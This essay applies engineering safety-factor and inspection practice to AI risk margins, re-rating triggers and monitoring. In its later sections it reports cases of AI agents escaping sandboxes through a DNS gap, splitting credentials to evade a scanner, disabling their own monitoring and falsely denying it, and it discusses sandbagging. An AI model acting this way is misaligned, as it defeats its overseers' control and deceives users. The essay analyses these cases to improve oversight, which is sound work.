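*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) treats probabilistic design and safety factors as complementary. Probabilities are especially useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure achieves, while safety factors are indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability. A firm with thousands of graded invoices can use the error rate for each kind of invoice to decide where to put its human checkers, and still set the page limit well below the model's capacity in case a supplier sends something unlike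 anything in the sample.

### What the EU code requires

European rules for the most advanced AI models require a safety margin but don't set its size. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that AI companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its chairs wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

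Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the code must normally define measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that suits the risk and takes into account the limits, changes and uncertainties of three things:

- the sources of risk, since a model's abilities may improve after the assessment;
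- the assessment, since testers may fail to draw out an ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, since someone may get around them, turn them off or subvert them.

Measure 4.2 allows the company to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires it to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator, a report that details its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The company may send this report through a secure channel instead of publishing it, so outsiders may never see the margins.

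The list is close to what Spangler expected a safety factor to cover. But a pipe designer who relied on judgement had decades of experience with similar pipes. A regulator can check whether an AI company has considered all three sources of uncertainty, but the code contains no figure or formula for deciding whether a 10 per cent allowance is too small or a tenfold allowance is enough.

The measure's reference to the historical accuracy of similar assessments may be its most useful phrase. A company could record how much each model's scores rose after release, as users found better ways to prompt and equip it, and base its next allowance on that record. AI developers would then have something like the measured bedding factors that engineers compare with their design values.

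### When more ability means more danger

Many of the code's tiers concern abilities that a developer hopes a model lacks, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The margin for a dangerous ability is the threshold minus the measured ability, so it shrinks with every improvement in the model.

A pipe that carries 1,350 D in the test machine can carry at least that much, which is all the buyer needs to know. A model that completes a four-hour hacking task can likewise do at least that much, but a developer who wants to rule out danger needs to know the most the model can do.

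Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current testing methods cannot establish such an upper limit, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything a model can do. In their best example, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent over several. A developer who had allowed for a tenfold underestimate would have planned for 50 per cent, which is still too low.

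Such an error can use up most of a margin. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and its latest model has completed 10-hour tasks in tests. The factor is 4, or two doublings. If each new generation follows the trend Faisal reports, doubling every 3.6 months, the developer's models will reach the threshold in about seven months. But if the latest model could already complete 30-hour tasks with better tools, they will reach it in only about six weeks.

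Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse can be incomplete, as long as testers find more of what a model can do than any attacker could. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. These advantages last only while the model's weights stay secret, and a hostile government might still outdo the testers. Barnett and Thiergart think this condition could be met in principle, but that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet it.

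The answer doesn't work for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human has drawn out. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can force a model to show an ability when people can supply examples of the task, such as known software flaws, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

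Engineers design culverts even though hydrologists can't prove an upper limit for floods, so a developer could argue that it doesn't need a proven upper limit either. This is partly right, and a long search by skilled testers that finds nothing should lower anyone's estimate of the danger. However, hydrologists can check their estimates against records from many streams over many years. AI developers can build a similar record for known tasks, but not for an ability that no model has yet shown.

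### Buffers in company frameworks

The first company frameworks tried to deal with this by testing often. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, with credit for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

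The frameworks relied on warning signs, which are weaker abilities that developers expect to see before the dangerous ones. This buffer works only if the gap between warning sign and danger is wider than the gap between tests. Suppose a company tests at 8 units of compute and again at 32. If the warning sign appears at 10 units and the danger at 50, the test at 32 falls between them and the company has time to act. If the danger appears at 30 instead, the model passes the test at 8 and is already dangerous by the test at 32.

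Fourfold spacing therefore guarantees a warning only if the dangerous ability takes more than four times as much compute as the warning sign. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown this. A single advance could also produce both at once, and then no spacing, however close, would give a warning.

Later changes to the policies make the margin harder for outsiders to follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Moving a threshold changes the margin even if the model stays the same. To tell whether a model is safer than the last one, a reader needs both measured against the same threshold.

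Anthropic has also weakened the link between a poor result and a decision to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some force, since a fixed rule written years earlier may fit a new model badly. But an engineer who finds a pipe too weak has to buy another one. If a company can overrun its margin without having to do anything, the margin only provides information.

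### How outside reviewers judged Anthropic's margin

Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, and argued that the assessment would also hold for later models within a stated scope. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as very low in February 2026 and low in August. The August rating is clearly worse, but nobody can calculate from these words how much margin was lost.

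To support its August rating, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. Hansson would call these safety barriers. Barriers are most valuable when they are independent, so that each still holds if the others fail.

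Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

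If they are right, most of the safety comes from one barrier, the models' limited ability, which weakens as models improve. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every 3.6 months, the best models of early December could complete tasks about 2.5 times as long as the best models of mid-July could. A strong safeguard might still hold against the newer models, but a rating based on limited ability provides little evidence about them.

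Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations. A filter that is switched off gives no protection, however many hours it resisted attack in a test. The EU code tells companies to allow for people deactivating safeguards, while Spangler thought a safety factor should not have to cover careless work. Spangler's advice suits this case better, because checking that a filter is running is easier and more effective than guessing how much margin would make up for its absence.

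METR later examined a different danger, with much more access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Both findings can be true because a company deliberately sets a warning threshold below the point of danger. But if the company and a reviewer with access to its data can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, neither can measure the model's distance from it very precisely.

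Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the broader criticism that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

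### A worked example

Setting a margin is easier for useful abilities, at least when the stakes are modest. In an example with invented numbers, a software company wants an AI agent to repair faults in its internal reporting tools. In tests on old repair jobs, the agent meets the company's standard on jobs that would take an employee up to 4 hours. A pilot gives a test-to-use ratio of 0.6 for job length. The company divides by a further 1.5 because staff may start handing over harder jobs before the next review.

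expected capacity in use = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 hours

limit = 2.4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.6 hours

The agent may therefore take on jobs of up to 1.6 hours, and people do the longer ones. This limit gives a factor of safety of only 1.5 against the expected capacity in use, although it looks like 2.5 against the test result.

Now suppose the pilot was small, and the company knows only that the ratio lies between 0.3 and 0.9:

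| True ratio | Capacity in use | Correct limit | Factor of safety if the limit is 1.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.25 |

The possible limits differ by a factor of 3, which matters more than the exact divisor. At the low end of that range, a limit of 1.6 hours exceeds what the agent can do from the first day. A larger pilot that narrowed the ratio to between 0.5 and 0.7 would put the limit between 1.3 and 1.9 hours, and would probably help the company more than debating whether to divide by 1.5 or 2.

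Even this range may be optimistic, because Naam's ratio of about 0.03 for work inside OpenAI would lower the limit to 5 minutes. A test that uses the company's own old jobs should do better than a public benchmark, but the company still has to measure the ratio.

The divisor also gives less protection than the same factor would on a pipe. Suppose the company's standard is 80 per cent success, and success falls with job length as steeply as it did for GPT-5. Cutting the limit from 2.4 hours to 1.6 raises success on the longest permitted jobs from 80 per cent to about 85. To halve the failure rate to 10 per cent, the company would have to divide the limit by about 2.7.

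Comparing the time the agent saves with the harm its failures cause can help the company decide where in the range to set the limit. A job that takes an employee 1.2 hours falls between the lowest and middle estimates of the limit. If the agent fails on one in five such jobs and costs almost nothing to run, using it saves time on average as long as each failure takes less than 6 hours to find and repair. The company could reasonably set the limit at 1.6 hours for faults in a report that someone reads the same day, but 0.8 hours is the better choice if a bad repair could corrupt records for weeks.

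### Questions for choosing a factor

Spangler had four reasons for accepting a safety factor of only 1.0 on concrete pipe, and the company can ask whether each one applies to its agent.

The safety factor should depend on whether a failure in a particular use could hurt anyone. A wrong total in an internal report won't, but the same agent could kill someone if it made a mistake while repairing the software that sets drug doses in a hospital. A factor that is right for one deployment may therefore be dangerously low for another with the same model.

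A pipe's strength class is a minimum, but the agent's 4-hour rating is an average over many jobs, so the agent may always fail at some kinds of 4-hour job. This is a reason to use a larger safety factor or to rate each kind of job separately.

The size of the margin depends partly on whether there is any reserve after the first error. A cracked pipe still has support from the soil around it. For similar protection, the company needs automatic checks, a colleague who reads each repair, and a saved copy of the old software. Adding these often costs less than lowering the limit.

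One consideration in choosing the margin is whether a failure will give warning. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of personal views, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. People notice evident failures and can usually fix them in time. A repair that crashes the reporting tool is an evident failure, but one that leaves out a category of sales is hidden, as is a deletion that an agent doesn't report, like the one in Gray Swan's test. The engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for bad behaviour may teach it to hide the behaviour, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones.

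For this company, a factor of 1.0 would be too low because the rating is only an average and some failures would stay hidden. A factor of 1.5 is defensible if someone reads every repair and the company can restore the old version.

### The gravest risks

The same engineer thinks that some AI risks are far beyond anything a responsible industry would accept. The highest risk that oil refining companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, and everyone involved knows the danger. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million.

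The engineer takes the risk of human extinction by AI to be 5 to 10 per cent, the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Five per cent is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Together, these measures would at best reduce a 5 per cent risk to 5 in 100,000, which is still 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer says that a mature industry facing a risk of this size would halt its operations, and complains that no major AI company had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions.

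The engineer doesn't discuss safety factors, but the argument about acceptable risk has consequences for them. Engineers choose a factor of 1.5 or 3 to cover errors of about that size, after seeing many similar structures stand or fall. Factors of that size can't make up for a risk thousands of times too high, and nobody can learn the right factor from repeated failures if a single failure means human extinction.

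One can object that the survey recorded opinions, not failure rates. As the engineer acknowledges, it also concerned the whole field over an unlimited time, not one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. These objections would matter more if the gap were smaller, but even if the experts' estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be well above Compton's limit. To reject the conclusion, one has to argue either that the true risk is many thousands of times lower than the survey suggests, or that the benefits justify a much higher limit than Compton's.

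For ordinary uses, there is a good case for acting on a rough margin. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe safety factors as a way to reach reasonable conclusions from incomplete data, and regard them as methods for making decisions rather than standards of what is right. Safety factors suit people who can't or won't put off a decision. The software company is in that position because its staff will probably use AI for repairs even if no one has measured the ratio precisely. A written limit of 1.6 hours may be wrong, but the company can check it against next month's failures and correct it.

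A developer can't correct a catastrophe in this way, so it can safely use a rough margin to justify stopping, but not to justify continuing. If tests show a model close to a dangerous threshold, the developer has good reason to stop, because better testing is more likely to reveal further abilities than to disprove the ones already shown. The developer learns much less from a wide gap, which may reflect the limits of the testers rather than those of the model.

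## Re-rating, restricting or withdrawing a system when conditions change

A company that sets a rough limit and plans to correct it later needs a way to find out when the limit is wrong. Road agencies find out by inspecting each culvert on a schedule and recalculating the load it can carry when something changes. If that load is too low, they restrict or close the road.

### Inspecting, posting and closing a culvert

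The US government's bridge inspection rules also cover large culverts. The current version, the Federal Register's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022), normally requires an inspection every 24 months. Inspectors rate a culvert's condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). A rating of 3 or less shortens the interval to 12 months, while a culvert in good condition that meets several other criteria can go up to 48 months between inspections. Hartmann (2022), in *National Bridge Inspection Standards Inspection Interval Guidance*, explains that state, federal and tribal agencies may set their own policies for these shorter and longer intervals.

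A condition rating describes damage, such as rust, cracks or a flattened barrel. An engineer has to calculate separately how much weight the damaged culvert can bear. The rules require a new load rating within three months of a change that warrants one, such as deterioration, rebuilding, a heavier permanent load or new legal limits on trucks. If the law starts to allow heavier trucks, the old rating no longer applies, even though the culvert is as strong as before.

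When legal trucks are too heavy for a structure, the owner has 30 days to post a weight limit. The owner must close a structure that cannot carry 3 tons. Posting a limit works because a culvert too weak for a loaded truck may still be safe for cars. Restricting an AI agent to shorter jobs gives less protection, because models sometimes fail at easy tasks. Taking away one of the agent's permissions is closer to a weight limit, since it at least reduces the worst damage the agent can do.

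Relining can postpone closure. A crew slides a new pipe into the old one and fills the gap with grout, which restores the strength but narrows the opening. A liner that reduces a 48-inch pipe to 42 inches removes 23 per cent of its area. Water may flow faster along the smooth liner than it did along corrugated steel, which can make up for the loss inside the barrel. But if the inlet limits the flow, the repaired culvert will pass less water in a flood, so the engineer must redo the flow rating as well as the load rating.

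Most culverts are too small for the federal inspection rules, which FHWA says apply to publicly owned highway bridges longer than 20 feet on public roads. A culvert counts as a bridge only if its opening measures more than 20 feet along the road, although a row of closely spaced pipes can qualify together. Spangler's 5-foot pipe, the 7.5-foot box in Barkhamsted and the 12-foot pipe in Hancock would all be exempt, though a state or town may inspect such culverts anyway.

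Inspection has limits even where the rules apply. The culvert that collapsed under Interstate 88 was 30 feet in diameter, according to the American Concrete Pipe Association, wide enough to count as a bridge. An inspector can find rust and erosion but can't tell whether a record flood will come before the next visit.

### Triggers for a new AI rating

A fixed schedule is not enough for an AI system, because the model, its tools and its users can all change between two reviews. The deployer also needs a list of events that trigger a new rating:

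| Trigger | What to measure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results on the old test, on past failures and on about 100 new jobs from real work | Keep the old version in service until the new one has its own rating |
| New tools or permissions | Forbidden actions the agent attempts, and the worst damage the new combination allows | Treat the old rating as void for the new set-up, and have a person approve each use of the new permission until testers finish |
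| New kinds of users | The error rate for the new group alone, and how its requests differ | Admit a small group first and check every result |
| Growth in use | Jobs per day, the length of the longest jobs, and the share that a person checks | Cap the number of jobs at what the checkers can handle, or add checkers |
| Rise in incidents | Failures and near misses per 1,000 jobs, by severity | Check more jobs at a first threshold, restrict the system at a second, and halt it after any severe incident |

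A deployer that rents a model over the internet may not control when the model changes, because the developer can update or retire a version. The deployer should ask for a fixed version and for notice of any change.

New permissions can change a system's risk as much as a new model can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to a summary from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. When staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, even though the model itself may be unchanged.

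Setting incident thresholds takes some arithmetic because the monthly count varies by chance. If a system has averaged 4 independent incidents a month, chance alone will produce 8 or more in about 5 per cent of months, and 10 or more in less than 1 per cent. If the true average doubles to 8, about 55 per cent of months will have 8 or more incidents, but only 28 per cent will have 10 or more. A threshold of 10 therefore gives few false alarms but may miss a doubling for several months. The deployer could start checking more jobs at 8 incidents and restrict the system at 10. Failures that share one cause should count as a single incident.

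Setting thresholds and actions in advance helps because no one yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, to pause development once a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. In August, the company announced that an unreleased model called Astra had reached that level and that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI, Astra had played no part in July's attack on Hugging Face, an AI firm whose systems other OpenAI models had broken into, so the trigger was a measured ability rather than harm the model had already done.

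### Good performance leads to heavier use

Unlike the flow through a culvert, the load on an AI system can grow because the system works well. People who get good results give it more jobs, then harder ones, and check its answers less carefully.

These effects multiply. A hypothetical company gives its agent 200 jobs in the first month. The agent fails at 5 per cent of them and the staff miss one failure in ten, so 10 jobs fail and 1 failure goes unnoticed. Six months later the agent has 1,000 jobs a month. Some are harder, so its failure rate rises to 8 per cent, and the staff now miss three failures in ten. Of the 80 failures, 24 go unnoticed. A manager who watches only the failure rate will see it rise from 5 to 8 per cent, while undetected failures have risen 24-fold.

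AI developers also face changing conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone on hard problems for long periods, which also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Success can also lead developers to use larger teams of agents. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI cites its use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of why research needs tighter controls. Few public users run that many agents.

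A spending cap or a limit on the number of jobs can slow this growth until the deployer has new results. If the agent is doing well, the cap restricts useful work, so the deployer should raise it when a fresh sample supports it. The deployer should check the sample without waiting for a complaint, because unnoticed failures produce no complaints.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's code of practice requires several forms of re-rating from companies that sign it:

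- Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power per answer or the actions open to the model.
- Measure 1.3 requires a review of the company's whole safety framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The review must consider the next 12 months and record any failure to follow the framework.
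- Measure 7.2, as described earlier, requires the company to state the conditions under which its safety justification would lapse.
- Measure 7.6 requires a new report when one of those conditions occurs. Other grounds include a material change in the model's abilities, tools or uses, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were unsound.

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if nothing relevant has changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

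Measure 7.2 is the most useful of these for a deployer to copy, because a company must say when its rating will end, and must do so before it has a commercial reason to keep it. The measure's weakness is the word "material". A bridge owner can compare a load with a limit, both in tons, but an AI company has to judge for itself whether a new tool or a new group of users has changed the risk enough to matter.

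When the risk is no longer acceptable, the code's options range from tighter usage rules to withdrawing or recalling the model. These measures work only while the company controls access to the model. If it has published the model's weights, it can stop distributing them but can't take back copies already downloaded.

The code and two state laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
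|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

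California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A yearly audit will often come too late to catch a fault in a particular model, but it can show whether the company acts when its own triggers are met.

The EU deadlines start only when the company learns that its model was involved, so even a 72-hour deadline is of little help if the company takes weeks to find the incident in its records. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June. The authorities didn't hear about it until September.

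These rules leave out most firms that use AI, just as the bridge rules leave out most culverts. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU code concerns only the most advanced models. Unlike the 20-foot span in the bridge rules, revenue is a property of the owner rather than of the thing being regulated. A small firm's agent could do serious harm in a hospital without coming under either set of AI rules, so such a firm has to set its own triggers.

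### Withdrawing a system and putting it back

OpenAI withdrew, repaired and re-rated its long-running model in 2026. The company had first given it to a limited group of staff and monitored it. The model soon behaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. In one case, its users had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, the model split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

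OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that evaluates a whole series of actions together instead of each one separately. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

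Other deployers would do well to follow this sequence, but the evidence for the repair is limited. Replaying old failures is like checking a rebuilt culvert only against the flood that destroyed the last one. The model also may not repeat an action on a second run. One of the misses that OpenAI called minor was a command that would have sent a stop signal to every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm only because it timed out. A deployer should record such an event as a near miss, based on what the command could have done.

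OpenAI's closest equivalent to closing a road was stopping a training run in September. On the 20th, an agent that should have been offline during a training task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

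OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause extended well beyond the model that had escaped, much as a road agency might close every crossing with the same faulty design. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments during the pause and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the findings. The company won't resume training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run instead.

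A developer that pauses training also needs a standard for resuming it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI describes full safety cases for AI as an aspiration, so it resumed training on a lower standard of proof than it recommends.

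OpenAI now has a faster way to stop a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system breaks down, the models' output stops too, an example of the safe-fail design described earlier. The system covers research jobs, not the services the public uses.

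In September, about 168 minutes passed between the start of the escape and the manual stop, if the alert took the full 15 minutes. A 35-second halt straight after the acknowledgement would have cut the total to less than 19 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem, so an even faster halt would hardly help. Closing a road has the same weakness, because drivers can reach the hole before anyone reports it.

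### Who should hold the monitoring

Soil or water can hide damage to a culvert, but a culvert can't alter its own inspection. An AI agent with access to a company's software sometimes can. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported in October. One agent had been told not to send messages while it searched old Slack conversations. Later, during a repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new system when it removed the link to the monitor so that its version would match an example. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the link.

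OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which a model pursues its task too hard, but says it has no satisfying explanation. Two cases don't show how common the behaviour is. The motive matters less for designing monitoring than the fact that both agents were able to do it, because an agent that removes a monitor by mistake leaves the same gap as one that does so to escape detection.

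When monitoring weakens, the trigger based on a rise in incidents also stops working. The number of recorded incidents falls because failures go unnoticed, and the deployer may take the drop as evidence that it can safely relax its limits.

Neither the agent nor the person using it should be able to change the monitoring. A separate team should control the alerts and records and approve any change to the software that produces them. This will be inconvenient for a company whose agents maintain much of its code, since the monitor is also code. Agents can still propose changes, as long as someone outside the project has to accept them.

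The team also needs to check that the monitor is working, because an absence of alerts could mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor is broken. The team could insert a harmless test violation every hour and halt the agent if no alert arrives. It should not rely on the agent's claim that the monitor is in place.

An outside reviewer can check the company's arrangements if the reviewer can also test the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Until someone does, OpenAI is like a bridge owner who has repaired a crack and signed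 the new inspection report alone.

State transport departments inspect many of their own bridges and culverts, so the separation recommended here is stricter than road practice. It is stricter because an AI system, unlike concrete, can react to its inspector. A company with capable agents has to guard against both errors by its own staff and changes made by the system it is inspecting.

### How long a rating lasts

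A galvanised steel culvert large enough to fall under the federal rules will be inspected every two years, or about 12 to 25 times over a life of 25 to 50 years. An AI model may be in service for only a few months before a new version replaces it. In June 2026 METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete continues to double every 3.6 months, it would grow about threefold between the EU code's six-monthly reports, tenfold between its yearly reviews and a hundredfold in the two years between ordinary bridge inspections. A model already in use doesn't follow this trend by itself, though better tools may extend what it can do. But an organisation that reviews its AI systems every two years would probably no longer be using any of the ones it rated last time.

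A model's short life also limits how good its rating can be. Suppose a firm can grade 50 jobs a day and replaces its model every 120 days. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 jobs without a failure, which takes 60 days, so it can use the rating for only half of the model's life. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 600 days, five times the model's life, so the firm could not justify that rating unless it tested faster or carried over evidence from earlier versions.

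Engineers can apply the lesson from a failure to the same kind of pipe for decades, but an AI model's behaviour can change sharply between releases, so an old model's record is only a first guess at how its replacement will behave.

Lessons about a model's surroundings last longer than its failure rate. A list of dangerous combinations of permissions, a test built from an old incident or a monitor that an agent can't turn off will still be useful when the model changes. The European Commission's code requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years, which may cover many generations of models. Those records will be worth consulting if they explain what caused each incident as well as naming the model version. OpenAI has abandoned the model that escaped in September, so nobody will need its failure rate, but every later model can be tested for the same escape through DNS.
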